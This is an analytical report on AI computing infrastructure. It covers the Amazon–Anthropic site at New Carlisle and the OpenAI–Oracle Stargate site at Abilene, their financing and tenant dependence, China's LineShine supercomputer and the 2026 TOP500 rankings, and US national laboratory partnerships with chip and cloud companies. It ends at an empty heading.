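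## New Carlisle and Abilene: sites built for Anthropic and OpenAI

SpaceX used Colossus itself before renting it out. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, and the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, each had a particular tenant from early on. Anthropic uses Amazon's chips at New Carlisle, and OpenAI uses Oracle's chips at Abilene.

Both sites took about sixteen months from the first land clearing to the first working buildings, based on the dates in Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* and *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. The table shows how their estimated IT power then grew.

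| Date | New Carlisle | Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 398 MW | 0 |
| September 2025 | 398 MW | 103 MW |
| December 2025 | 626 MW | 206 MW |
| March 2026 | 910 MW | 206 MW |
| May 2026 | 910 MW | 412 MW |
| September 2026 | 910 MW | 618 MW |
| November 2026 | 1,037 MW | 824 MW |

Both sites grew a little more slowly than expected. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) forecast that total power, including cooling, would pass one gigawatt at New Carlisle in January 2026 and at Abilene in July 2026. With the usual allowance for cooling and other losses, New Carlisle reached one gigawatt in about March 2026 and Abilene in November 2026 at the earliest.

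The last row of the table is the least certain. In June, satellite images showed generators and cooling equipment still under construction at New Carlisle's two newest buildings. Epoch AI assumes that both buildings were operating by October, based on how long a building usually takes after its roof is finished. Oracle said in September that it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings, or 618 megawatts. Epoch AI counts the other two from 1 November, but Oracle still called the campus "nearly complete" in a statement later that month. Without those two buildings, Abilene would have 764,000 H100-equivalents instead of 1,019,000, and would fall from second to fifth among the world's AI data centres.

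### Amazon's chips in Indiana

Amazon's New Carlisle development, Project Rainier, covers 1,200 acres of former farmland and will eventually have at least 30 buildings. TelcoNews reports that Amazon chose the site for its access to transmission lines and for supportive local policies, and that the local utility worked with Amazon on the high-voltage equipment. So Amazon had a grid connection from the start, whereas xAI had to begin with gas turbines.

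In October 2025 the head of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. Epoch AI counts these as 300,000 H100-equivalents. At that ratio, the site had about 1.1 million chips in spring 2026 and has nearly 1.4 million now. This is consistent with what Anthropic said in April, that it was using over one million Trainium2 chips to train and run Claude, though some of those were at other Amazon sites.

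The chips work in groups of 64, which Amazon calls UltraServers. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), each group has four servers with 16 chips apiece, and an interconnect called NeuronLink carries data between the chips. The first 500,000 chips would make almost 8,000 groups.

Epoch AI expects Amazon to finish fourteen more buildings by March 2028 and fill them with Trainium3, Amazon's next chip. They would add 928,000 H100-equivalents and 888 megawatts, or about 1,045 H100-equivalents per megawatt. That is a third more computing power per megawatt than the present buildings provide, but still less than Oracle gets from its Nvidia chips at Abilene today.

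New Carlisle's cost is uncertain. Converge Digest's *AWS Activates Project Rainier Data Center Campus* gives $11 billion, which would make it the largest capital investment in Indiana's history, while Epoch AI estimates $39.3 billion. Amazon's $11 billion figure probably leaves out most of the chips, since Epoch AI's typical cost for the building, land and power equipment alone is $14 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI's estimates come to $37.9 billion per gigawatt at both New Carlisle and Abilene, so it evidently applies the same rate to Amazon's own chips and to Nvidia's. Amazon doesn't pay Nvidia's prices for its own chips, so New Carlisle may well have cost less than $39 billion.

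Amazon had also invested $8 billion in Anthropic by 2025. In April 2026 it added $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more if certain commercial milestones are met, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. In the same agreement, Anthropic committed to spending more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years in return for up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity.

Some of Amazon's investment will therefore come back to it as revenue, as Microsoft's did with OpenAI. But Anthropic owes Amazon at least $110 billion, so even if Amazon invests the full $33 billion, the rest has to come from customers or other investors. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* quotes Amazon's report of a $12.3 billion gain in a single quarter, mostly from its "nonvoting preferred stock in Anthropic". Because those shares carry no votes, Amazon's influence over Anthropic comes mainly from being its supplier.

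### Why cloud companies design their own chips

Google has gone furthest in replacing Nvidia's chips with its own. At the end of 2025 it owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, almost 4 million of them from TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The TPU estimate ranges from 3.1 to 4.5 million, so TPUs could make up about 60% to 90% of the total. Amazon still got most of its AI computing power from Nvidia chips then, and Epoch AI notes that Meta and Microsoft produce far fewer of their own chips than Google and Amazon.

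Companies design their own chips mainly to save money. Nvidia sells its best chips for several times what they cost to make, and a company with its own design keeps the difference. But designing a chip and writing its software is expensive, so only a very large buyer saves money overall. If a chip costs $10,000 to make, Nvidia charges $30,000 for a similar one, and the design costs $2 billion, the company saves $20,000 per chip and recovers the design cost after 100,000 chips. Amazon would reach that number with less than a tenth of the chips at New Carlisle. The US government, which needed about 44,000 chips for El Capitan, would never buy enough to recover the cost.

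A company with its own chips is also better placed when Nvidia cannot meet demand or raises its prices. But it still depends on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes the most advanced chips for Nvidia, Google and Amazon.

The chips are less useful to outsiders because most AI software was written for Nvidia's chips, and programmers have to adapt it before it runs well on others. Amazon benefits from a very large tenant willing to do this work. Data Centre Magazine's *AWS* reports that Anthropic also contributes to the design of the infrastructure, so Amazon can learn what a frontier developer needs before building the next version.

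Google can now supply chips to Anthropic without owning them. Augment reports that two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, have been arranging about $36 billion of debt for a separate company that will buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for use in data centres in several states. The lenders would bear part of the risk that a cloud company normally takes.

### From Crusoe to OpenAI

At Abilene, several companies split the roles that Amazon filled at New Carlisle. Lancium, an energy company, developed the campus on which the site stands. Crusoe, a data-centre developer, built the site and owns it jointly with two investment firms, Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure. Oracle leases the buildings, installs its own Nvidia chips in them and sells the computing to OpenAI.

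xAI considered the Abilene site before OpenAI did but walked away, according to Siegler, and Microsoft then decided against leasing it for OpenAI. OpenAI was unhappy with the capacity it was getting from Microsoft, according to The Decoder, and made a separate agreement with Oracle, which took a 15-year lease.

The owners raised the money in two stages. For the first two buildings, they formed a $3.4 billion joint venture in October 2024 and borrowed $2.3 billion. For the other six, they borrowed $7.1 billion from a group of banks led by JPMorgan Chase. CommercialSearch's *Blue Owl JV Lands $7.1B for Data Center Project* puts the whole development at $15 billion. The *Financial Times*, as quoted by Siegler, gives similar totals of $9.6 billion in loans and about $5 billion in cash from Crusoe and Blue Owl.

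These sums paid for the buildings and their power supply. If Epoch AI's estimate of $31.2 billion for the complete site is right, Oracle's chips and other hardware cost about $16 billion of that, or $40,000 for each of the 400,000 chips the eight buildings can hold.

| Party | What it has at Abilene | What it is owed | What happens if OpenAI stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crusoe, Blue Owl and Primary Digital | The buildings | Rent from Oracle for 15 years | They lose money only if Oracle stops paying too |
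| JPMorgan and other banks | Loans of about $9.6 billion to the owners | Repayment with interest | They lose money only after the owners' $5 billion is gone |
| Oracle | The chips and the lease | Fees from OpenAI | It loses the fees but still owes the rent |
| OpenAI | The use of the chips | Computing power | It loses its largest data centre |

Sacra's *Crusoe as hyperscaler capacity wholesaler* cites internal projections that Crusoe would earn $11 million in lease revenue from the site in 2025 and about $250 million in 2026. Both figures are below the interest on $9.6 billion, which would be $480 million a year at 5%. The projections may cover only Crusoe's share, or they may be low because half of the buildings were not ready until September 2026 or later.

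Oracle has the most to lose because its lease at Abilene lasts fifteen years, while its contract with OpenAI lasts only five. Scott (2026) puts that contract, which covers several sites, at $300 billion, or an average of $60 billion a year. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing from all its suppliers in 2026, so OpenAI will have to keep growing quickly just to pay Oracle. If it doesn't, Oracle could rent the chips to others, but it would have to rent out a great many at once, probably when demand for AI had fallen.

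According to *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026), a highly critical analysis, Oracle has $135 billion of debt and a further $300 billion of binding commitments for leases and equipment purchases. OpenAI accounts for about 45%, or roughly $300 billion, of the $664 billion that customers have committed to pay Oracle. In July 2026 the rating agency S&P cut Oracle to BBB-, its lowest investment-grade rating. An $18 billion loan for the Stargate site in New Mexico reportedly traded at 90 cents on the dollar.

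By mid-November, insuring Oracle's debt against default cost about 3% of the insured amount per year, up from less than 0.6% twelve months before. If investors expect to lose 60% of their money in a default, that price implies a default risk of about 5% a year (3% ÷ 0.6). The actual risk is probably lower, because sellers of this insurance charge extra for taking it on. Dubitsky thinks Oracle is already close to default, which would be a much higher risk than these prices imply.

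Oracle says it has all the money it needs to fulfil the contract. It sold shares and bonds in November, and Dina (2026), in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*, reports that the company dismissed in advance any media stories to the contrary. The funding is more reassuring about Oracle's ability to finish the data centres than about OpenAI's ability to pay for them. According to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026), the plan also depends partly on vendor financing, in which suppliers let Oracle pay later, which is also debt.

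### The $500 billion announcement

In January 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank announced Stargate at the White House with President Trump. They said the joint venture would start with $100 billion and eventually invest $500 billion in American data centres.

The Abilene project predates the Stargate announcement, though it became the main example of it. Builders had been clearing land there since May 2024, and the owners had formed their venture in October. Months after the announcement, the Stargate venture had still not invested in the site, according to the *Financial Times*. heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* reported that OpenAI and Oracle were planning a further 4.5 gigawatts, apparently without SoftBank, at what OpenAI also called "Stargate sites". The name now covers most of OpenAI's large American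 projects, regardless of who pays for them.

By April 2026 there were seven such sites, with more than 9 gigawatts planned. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found construction or land clearing at all of them. SoftBank is to own the hardware at two of the sites, in Milam County, Texas, and Lordstown, Ohio, and Oracle at the other five. Only Abilene was running, and its estimated cost of $31.2 billion is about 6% of the $500 billion.

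The second site, at Shackelford, about 20 kilometres from Abilene, is close to opening. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects that it will have 1,400 megawatts of IT power and cost $53 billion. Oracle said in November that the campus had all its permits and would receive its first racks of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips within weeks. Completing both sites as planned would use about a sixth of the promised money.

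Oracle and OpenAI planned to expand Abilene from 1.2 gigawatts of total power to about 2, but dropped the plan in March 2026. PFI's *DC deals go short* (2026) attributes this to difficult financing negotiations and OpenAI's changing needs. OpenAI moved the capacity to other locations, and Microsoft took over the neighbouring 900-megawatt project. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* gives late 2028 as the expected completion date for the New Mexico site. But the Russian technology website ServerNews reported in July that the research firm SemiAnalysis thought gas supply problems could delay completion by a year or two.

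The Ohio site is mainly a server factory and will probably have no more than 0.3 gigawatts of computing. The town has since banned further data centres. There is also local opposition in Michigan.

In August 2026, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from a SoftBank subsidiary (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). The campus would be bigger than the seven Stargate sites combined. Stargate is still far from what its founders promised, but it is not a failure. The companies have built one very large data centre, have started on several more, and are relying on lenders for most of the rest.

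### What governments did at the two sites

The tenants and all the known owners and lenders at Abilene are private, but some people mistook Stargate for a government programme because the president took part in the announcement. Kirkland & Ellis, a law firm that worked on the Abilene financing, made this mistake in its press release *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025), which calls Stargate "an estimated $500 billion federal government initiative". The president's publicity and political support may have made it easier to find investors, but the companies had already leased the site and begun building.

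State and local authorities were more involved in the construction. Abilene needed an air permit for its gas turbines, and its builders had to file their construction plans with a state agency. In May 2026, Amazon applied for an air permit for the next phase of New Carlisle. A regulator can delay or limit a project by refusing such a permit, but it doesn't decide what the chips compute or who may use them.

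Indiana and Texas also exempt equipment in large data centres from state sales tax. If computing hardware makes up two-thirds of Epoch AI's $39.3 billion figure for New Carlisle, it cost about $26 billion. Indiana's sales tax is 7%, so exempting all of that hardware would save Amazon up to $1.8 billion, three times the price of El Capitan, without giving the state a share in the machine.

### Landlords and tenants

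Amazon has more control over New Carlisle than any one party has over Abilene. It owns the site, designs the chips and decides when to replace them, so Anthropic has only one company to negotiate with. At Abilene, OpenAI depends on Oracle for the chips, and Oracle depends on Crusoe and its partners for the buildings. This arrangement spread a cost of perhaps $31 billion over several companies and their lenders, but it also required more parties to agree before the site could expand. In March 2026 they did not agree on an expansion.

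Oracle could replace OpenAI as a tenant more easily than Amazon could replace Anthropic. Nearly every AI developer has software that runs on Nvidia's chips, but few have experience with more than a million Trainium chips. This makes Amazon and Anthropic harder to separate, whatever their contract allows.

Many observers think frontier developers depend too much on the companies that rent them computing capacity. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, bases this view on the prospectus that Anthropic published in October before selling shares to the public. Anthropic has promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, about seven times its annual revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when it took in $16.8 billion. It owes much of this whether or not it uses the capacity, while its customers can often leave with little or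 no notice.

Anthropic's amended prospectus states its minimum payments to three suppliers, according to Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

| Supplier | Minimum payment | Share of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | 44% |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | 40% |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | 16% |

All three develop their own AI models, and Google's compete directly with Anthropic's. Such a supplier could give its own researchers the newest chips first, or offer worse terms when the contract is due for renewal.

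The same figures also support the opposite view, since each supplier gets less than half of the total. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* argues that Anthropic has more room for error than a smaller developer because it has deliberately spread its computing across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others. If one of them is late or too expensive, Anthropic can place its next order with another.

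The contracts also protect the tenants in other ways. Anthropic owes its minimum payments only as suppliers deliver the capacity, so a supplier that builds too slowly is paid later. Its agreement with Amazon lets it buy future generations of Amazon's chips but doesn't require it to. OpenAI was able to give up the expansion at Abilene that the Stargate partners had planned.

Oracle may depend more on OpenAI than OpenAI does on it. OpenAI accounts for almost half of Oracle's committed future revenue, but OpenAI also rents computing capacity from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and CoreWeave. Oracle therefore has good reason to ease its terms if OpenAI runs short of money. Amazon likewise stands to lose both rent and the value of its large shareholding if Anthropic fails.

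Both views are partly right, because bargaining power changes over the life of a contract. A developer about to place a $100 billion order can make several suppliers compete for it. Once its models are running on a million chips at one site, it cannot move them quickly. Only about five sites worldwide have more than 700,000 H100-equivalents, and all of them already have users. The same Morningstar analyst warns that contracted capacity may lack power or permits, and having several suppliers does not help a tenant if all of them are late.

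Anthropic is in a better position to change this than it was a year ago. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its cash at $131 billion, nearly half the minimum it owes the three cloud companies. Forlini reports that Anthropic now plans to set up its own data centres. If it fills them with leased TPUs, it will rely less on cloud companies and more on lenders, who will expect payment even if demand for its models falls. Kahn puts its total commitments, including such leases, at up to $750 billion.

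## China's LineShine and the TOP500 ranking of 2026

The TOP500 is the best evidence that governments still lead in computing. Public institutions operate all five exascale machines on the list, and no company's machine ranks above sixth. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, first led the list in June 2026 and stayed first in November. The table uses TOP500's June figures.

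| Rank | Machine | Operator | Linpack score | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LineShine | National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, China | 2.198 exaflop/s | 42.2 MW |
| 2 | El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, US | 1.809 exaflop/s | 29.7 MW |
| 3 | Frontier | Oak Ridge National Laboratory, US | 1.353 exaflop/s | 24.6 MW |
| 4 | Aurora | Argonne National Laboratory, US | 1.012 exaflop/s | 38.7 MW |
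| 5 | JUPITER Booster | Jülich Supercomputing Centre, Germany | 1.000 exaflop/s | 15.8 MW |

### An exascale machine without GPUs

The other four machines get most of their speed from GPUs, but LineShine has none. In a typical GPU machine, the central processor runs the program and sends the heavy arithmetic to a separate chip with its own memory, so data have to travel between the two. According to *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026), LineShine instead uses a processor called the LX2, which has 304 cores, each with its own circuits for multiplying matrices. The machine has 45,360 of these processors.

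An LX2 performs 60.3 trillion operations a second at 64 bits, almost as many as an Nvidia H100. At 16 bits it reaches 241 trillion, about a quarter of the H100's speed. Its designers evidently prioritised scientific simulation over training large AI models.

LineShine reached 80% of its theoretical peak on Linpack, compared with 64% for El Capitan. It also leads on HPCG, which resembles many scientific programs more closely than Linpack does, with 22.0 petaflop/s to El Capitan's 17.4, even though the combined speed of its fast memory is about a fifth lower.

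Scientists are already using the whole machine for research. Dongarra reports that one team screened 10 trillion possible drug compounds in 22.6 hours, and another simulated a network the size of the human brain, with 86 billion neurons. Researchers entered 14 LineShine projects for the 2026 Gordon Bell prizes, which reward outstanding scientific computing, and six became finalists.

LineShine is also almost entirely a public machine. Its chief designer, Lu Yutong, is a professor at Sun Yat-sen University and directs the national centres in Shenzhen and Guangzhou. The listed builder, Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center Co., Ltd., is formally a company. But "Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center" is another name for the national centre in Shenzhen, so the builder is probably not an independent supplier.

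### The effect of US export controls

In April 2021 the US government put the Shenzhen centre on its Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology to listed organisations. In October 2022 the government restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to all of China. Work on LineShine's hardware began in 2023, when the centre could no longer buy the GPUs that an American laboratory would have used.

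The Next Web's *China takes the supercomputer crown without US chips* attributes LineShine's lack of GPUs to a shortage of them in China, whose own GPU makers are several years behind Nvidia and AMD. Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* emphasises the time saved by not moving data between CPUs and GPUs. Both explanations could be true. Japan's Fugaku also had no GPUs, although Japan was free to buy them, so the design makes sense for science even without export controls.

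Shenzhen Government Online describes the hardware and software as "fully domestically developed", which is a slight exaggeration because the LX2 uses an instruction set from Arm, a British company. *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing* (Morgan, 2026) reports that the centre designed the processor with Huawei, China's largest maker of telecommunications equipment. Lockwood points out that Huawei also supplied some of the mathematical software. But Dongarra could not establish which factory made the processors or what process it used, so it is unclear how much of the manufacturing was Chinese.

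Jimmy Goodrich, a technology policy researcher at the University of California, said in Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) that China wanted to convince the world that export controls were useless "by hoping we ignore the details". LineShine performs only about 15% fewer Linpack operations per watt than El Capitan, which is impressive for a machine built without American processors. But it is much weaker for AI, which the controls largely targeted, with a theoretical 16-bit speed of about 11 exaflop/s, a quarter of El Capitan's.

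### Why most companies stay off the list

Most of the large cloud companies do not submit their AI systems to the TOP500. Goodrich told Reuters that if they did, LineShine "would not crack the top five". A company would need about 56,000 H100s on one network to match LineShine, if each chip ran as fast as those in Microsoft's Eagle. Several companies own far more than that, and Colossus alone would probably have scored well above LineShine. But Goodrich's claim is less certain for Linpack than for AI work, because Google's and Amazon's own chips are designed for low-precision arithmetic and Nvidia's newer chips are slower than the H100 at 64-bit arithmetic.

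A company loses income while its chips are running Linpack. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to*, calls the test a distraction for owners of private clusters. At the $5.27 per GPU-hour that Anthropic first agreed to pay SpaceX, 56,000 chips bring in about $7 million a day. LineShine's run took four and a half hours, so a run of that length would cost less than $1.5 million. Preparation takes much longer, as Oak Ridge found with Frontier, and a week of tests would cost about $50 million.

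The large cloud companies could afford this, so cost cannot be the whole reason. They would also gain very little from a Linpack score, because their customers want to know how fast a system trains or runs AI models. Competitors could use the score to work out how many chips work together and how well the network connects them. Public laboratories used to need the score more. In *HPC In An AI World*, Lockwood recalls that it helped convince politicians that their money was well spent, and adds that politicians now understand numbers of GPUs and gigawatts instead.

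Some companies do take part. The table gives examples from the June 2026 list.

| Rank | System | Company | Linpack score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | HPC7 | Eni, Italy | 571.5 petaflop/s |
| 7 | Eagle | Microsoft, US | 561.2 petaflop/s |
| 8 | HPC6 | Eni, Italy | 477.9 petaflop/s |
| 21 | CHIE-4 | SoftBank, Japan | 135.4 petaflop/s |
| 85 | Portage | Hewlett Packard Enterprise, US | 24.5 petaflop/s |
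| 364 | SSC-24 Energy Module | Samsung, South Korea | 3.8 petaflop/s |
| 452 | AMD Ouranos | Atos, France | 3.0 petaflop/s |

The newest machine at Eni, an oil and gas company roughly 30% owned by the Italian state, uses the same chips as El Capitan. The TOP500 also includes many systems at cloud and telecommunications companies, mainly Chinese ones. Morgan leaves these systems out of his analysis because they do not do scientific work. None of the world's five largest AI data centres is in the top ten.

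### China's missing machines

Governments also keep machines off the TOP500. Reuters says China stopped submitting systems in 2023, after years of American export controls, but China had already been withholding its best ones. OceanLight, a government supercomputer in Qingdao, was running by 2021 and has a theoretical peak of about 1.5 exaflop/s. Morgan puts another, Tianhe-3A in Guangzhou, at 2.05 exaflop/s.

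If both machines ran Linpack at 74% of their peak, as China's TaihuLight did, they would score about 1.1 and 1.5 exaflop/s and would now rank fifth and third. In 2021 OceanLight would have been more than twice as fast as Fugaku, the official leader, so the TOP500 probably had the wrong machine in first place that year, though either way the leader was a government machine.

China had a political reason not to publish its supercomputers' scores, since a record might have led the United States to tighten its export controls. By 2026 it also had a reason to publish, because it could use LineShine to advertise Chinese processors. Addison Snell, who runs a supercomputer research firm, told Reuters that he was surprised by the decision to submit LineShine, not by its speed.

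China's return to the list is so far very limited. It had 63 systems on the list in late 2024, according to TOP500, and only 18 in November 2026, when it ranked seventh among countries. The United States had 163. These counts are a poor measure of how many supercomputers either country has, because some centres don't take part. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) reports that even in the United States, a large public centre in Illinois refuses to do so.

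Counting classified machines could change the order at the top of the TOP500. El Capitan is on the list only because Livermore ran Linpack and published the score before moving the machine to a classified network. An intelligence agency might never publish a score. At El Capitan's energy efficiency, a secret machine twice as fast as LineShine would need about 72 megawatts, which a government could probably supply at an existing military site without much notice. A rival to Colossus 2 would be much harder to hide from satellites and from anyone who tracks chip sales.

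### Comparing the machines at mixed precision

HPL-MxP, a version of Linpack, gives a better idea of how the machines would perform on AI work. It lets a machine solve the equations roughly at low precision and then correct the answer. To solve 3*x* = 1, for example, suppose the machine has only a rough value of 0.3 for one third and starts with *x* = 0.3. Three times 0.3 is 0.9, which is 0.1 too low. Multiplying that error by 0.3 gives a correction of 0.03, so *x* becomes 0.33, and the next round gives 0.333. In a large system of equations, the rough solution takes nearly all the work, so a machine with fast low-precision circuits can reach a 64-bit answer much sooner.

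These are the seven highest scores in June 2026:

| Machine | Linpack (exaflop/s) | HPL-MxP (exaflop/s) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2 |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4 |
| LineShine | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 |
| JUPITER Booster | 1.000 | 7.92 | 7.9 |
| HPC7 (Eni) | 0.572 | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| CHIE-4 (SoftBank) | 0.135 | 3.3 | 24.4 |

LineShine falls to fourth place, barely ahead of JUPITER, which uses less than half as much electricity. Governments still hold the first five places, but SoftBank's result suggests this is only because the largest AI companies are absent.

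CHIE-4 is small by those companies' standards. The TOP500 lists it with 662,256 cores. A server of its type counts as 1,296 cores, with 112 in the central processors and 148 in each of eight Nvidia B200 chips, so CHIE-4 has 511 servers and 4,088 B200s. At the same speed per chip, about 21,000 B200s would match El Capitan's score, though a company would need somewhat more in practice because larger machines lose some speed to communication. A company that ran HPL-MxP for a day on about 40,000 chips, a tenth of a site like Abilene, could probably take first place.

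HPL-MxP also has flaws as a measure. Lockwood (2025) reports in *SC'25 recap* that the benchmark's rules did not specify how to treat different low precisions. A Japanese public research institute ran the benchmark on one machine at both 16 and 8 bits, and the machine took both sixth and tenth place on the same list. Its two scores in the June 2026 table are 2.37 and 1.22 exaflop/s. Ordinary Linpack has the opposite problem of overly strict rules. The TOP500 does not allow machines to emulate 64-bit arithmetic on their AI circuits, even when the answer is equally accurate.

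### A record low for new systems

Only 27 of the 500 systems on the November 2026 list were new, the fewest ever. The fastest newcomer was Hangang, at a public research institute in South Korea, which came twelfth with 342.6 petaflop/s. The combined speed of all 500 systems rose by 4.4% in six months, to 19.57 exaflop/s, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026).

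The organisers attribute the record low to growth moving to "AI factories", large data centres for AI. They also say that owners are moving from capability systems, which run one very large problem, to capacity systems, which run many jobs for many users, according to a Chinese news report, *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026). Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, also links the record low to AI data centres absorbing new hardware.

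This fits what is known about chip sales. At Eagle's speed per chip, about 500,000 H100s would match the whole list's combined Linpack score, and that many chips would be only about a fortieth of the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025. But AI is probably not the only cause of the low turnover, because China used to supply many of the new entries and now submits few. Morgan also blames public budgets, much more than any technical obstacle, for the list's slow growth in speed.

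### China's company-owned AI computing

In China, too, the machine at the top of the TOP500 provides only a small part of the country's AI computing power. By Dongarra's figures, LineShine can perform about 40 × 10^18 8-bit operations a second, equivalent to about 20,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned about 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or roughly a million H100-equivalents. LineShine would add 2% to that total. Colossus 2 has more than 70 times LineShine's AI computing power.

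Company ownership may mean less in China, where the state directs business more closely. China Telecom's cloud division, for example, has a new system on the November list, built with Chinese processors and AI chips. Pilz and colleagues would class it as private because a company owns it, but the Chinese state controls that company, so it makes more sense to count the system as public.

Huawei's computing is harder to classify as company or government computing. Epoch AI published a study in November 2026 of the company's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, one of ten areas where the government has encouraged data centre clusters. Huawei is not state-owned, but it helped the Shenzhen centre design LineShine's processor, and export controls have given it and the government a common interest in replacing American chips. The state can influence where Huawei builds and which technologies it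 develops, but that is different from operating the site or deciding what each chip computes.

Whether Chinese companies' chips count as the government's matters for understanding China but makes little difference to governments' share of the world's AI computing power. Counting all of them would raise that share by about five percentage points. This figure may leave out chips smuggled into China. If it leaves out all of them and Epoch AI's highest estimate of the smuggling is right, the increase would be about 13 points.

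## US national laboratories' partnerships with chip and cloud companies

Government and company machines are becoming harder to tell apart in the United States too. In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced four supercomputers for its Oak Ridge and Argonne laboratories. For three of them, the government and companies are to share both the investment and the computing power.

To buy Frontier and El Capitan, the U.S. Department of Energy asked manufacturers for bids, paid for much of the design work and waited years for delivery. In *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025), the department promised that joint investment would cut the wait "from years to months". According to an official cited in The Star's *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership* (2025), the department hosts the computers, the companies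 provide the machines and the capital, and both sides share the computing power. One of the four machines doesn't fit this model because it is an ordinary government purchase.

| | Lux | Discovery | Equinox | Solstice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Oak Ridge | Oak Ridge | Argonne | Argonne |
| Main companies | AMD, HPE | HPE, AMD | Nvidia, Oracle | Nvidia, Oracle |
| Funding | Joint investment | Government purchase | Joint investment | Joint investment |
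| AI chips | Just over 4,000 AMD MI355X | AMD MI430X | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell in the original plan |
| Date first given | Early 2026 | Delivery in 2028, operation in 2029 | First half of 2026 | None |
| Latest known state | Running since November 2026 | Awaiting delivery | Planning stage in June 2026 | Planning stage in June 2026 |

### Lux

The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility operates Lux and Frontier for the US Department of Energy. Lux has just over 500 servers, each with eight AMD MI355X chips. AMD was already selling the chip when the department announced Lux, so the project did not have to wait for a new one.

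Lux entered the TOP500 in 14th place on 16 November 2026, with 220.8 petaflop/s, almost thirteen months after it was announced. Four days later, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reported that the machine was live. Lux was quick by the department's standards, since Frontier took about three and a half years from contract to acceptance, but it missed its original date of early 2026 by several months.

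The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility allocates 3.5 million node-hours a year, about 80% of what 500 servers could supply running continuously (a node-hour is one server used for one hour). Half goes to the Genesis Mission, the government's programme for using AI in science. The other half is for paying users. AMD uses some of this half to develop and test its own products, and offers some to public or private partners.

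A paying partner must buy at least 175,000 node-hours over six months, enough to keep about 40 servers busy. Five partners buying the minimum would fill the paid half of Lux, leaving nothing for AMD. At the $5.27 per GPU-hour that Anthropic first agreed to pay SpaceX, the minimum would cost about $7.4 million, though OLCF charges its own rate. EconoTimes' *Arena Physica Plans Heaviside Training on AMD-Powered Lux* (2026) reports that Arena Physica, a private company, wants to use the machine to train a model of electromagnetic fields for designing chips and communications equipment. The company will work with AMD but has not disclosed how much time it will get.

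According to Bloomberg Government's *AMD's AI Chips to Power Supercomputers at Energy Department Lab* (2025), Lux and Discovery involve $1 billion of public and private investment. The announcements do not include a breakdown between the two sources. The hardware at Colossus and Abilene cost roughly $35,000 to $40,000 per chip, and at those prices Lux would cost about $140 million to $160 million. That would leave around $850 million for Discovery, which the government is buying in the usual way. The new partnership model therefore probably covers only about 15% of the deal, and AMD's own contribution is smaller still.

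Neither the department nor OLCF says who owns the Lux hardware. The department could own it and sell time on it to AMD, or AMD could own it and keep it in the department's building. Department ownership seems more likely, because OLCF runs Lux "on behalf of DOE" and charges paying users the department's standard rate.

Oracle's role in the Lux supercomputer is also unclear. OLCF announced in *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE’s newest AI supercomputers* (2025) that Lux would use Oracle's cloud infrastructure, but its current description of the machine doesn't mention Oracle.

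### Discovery

Discovery will replace Frontier as Oak Ridge National Laboratory's main supercomputer. The laboratory had been willing to consider a successor housed in someone else's data centre, but Discovery will be at Oak Ridge.

HPE will build Oak Ridge's Discovery supercomputer with AMD's MI430X, a version of AMD's AI chip that keeps features scientists need. Nvidia has been cutting native 64-bit speed, but AMD evidently still thinks scientific buyers justify a separate chip. The Department of Energy expects Discovery to be far faster than Frontier, though Oak Ridge's director, Stephen Streiffer, told reporters he could not predict by how much. When Discovery opens in 2029, Frontier will have been in full use for about six years.

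### Equinox and Solstice

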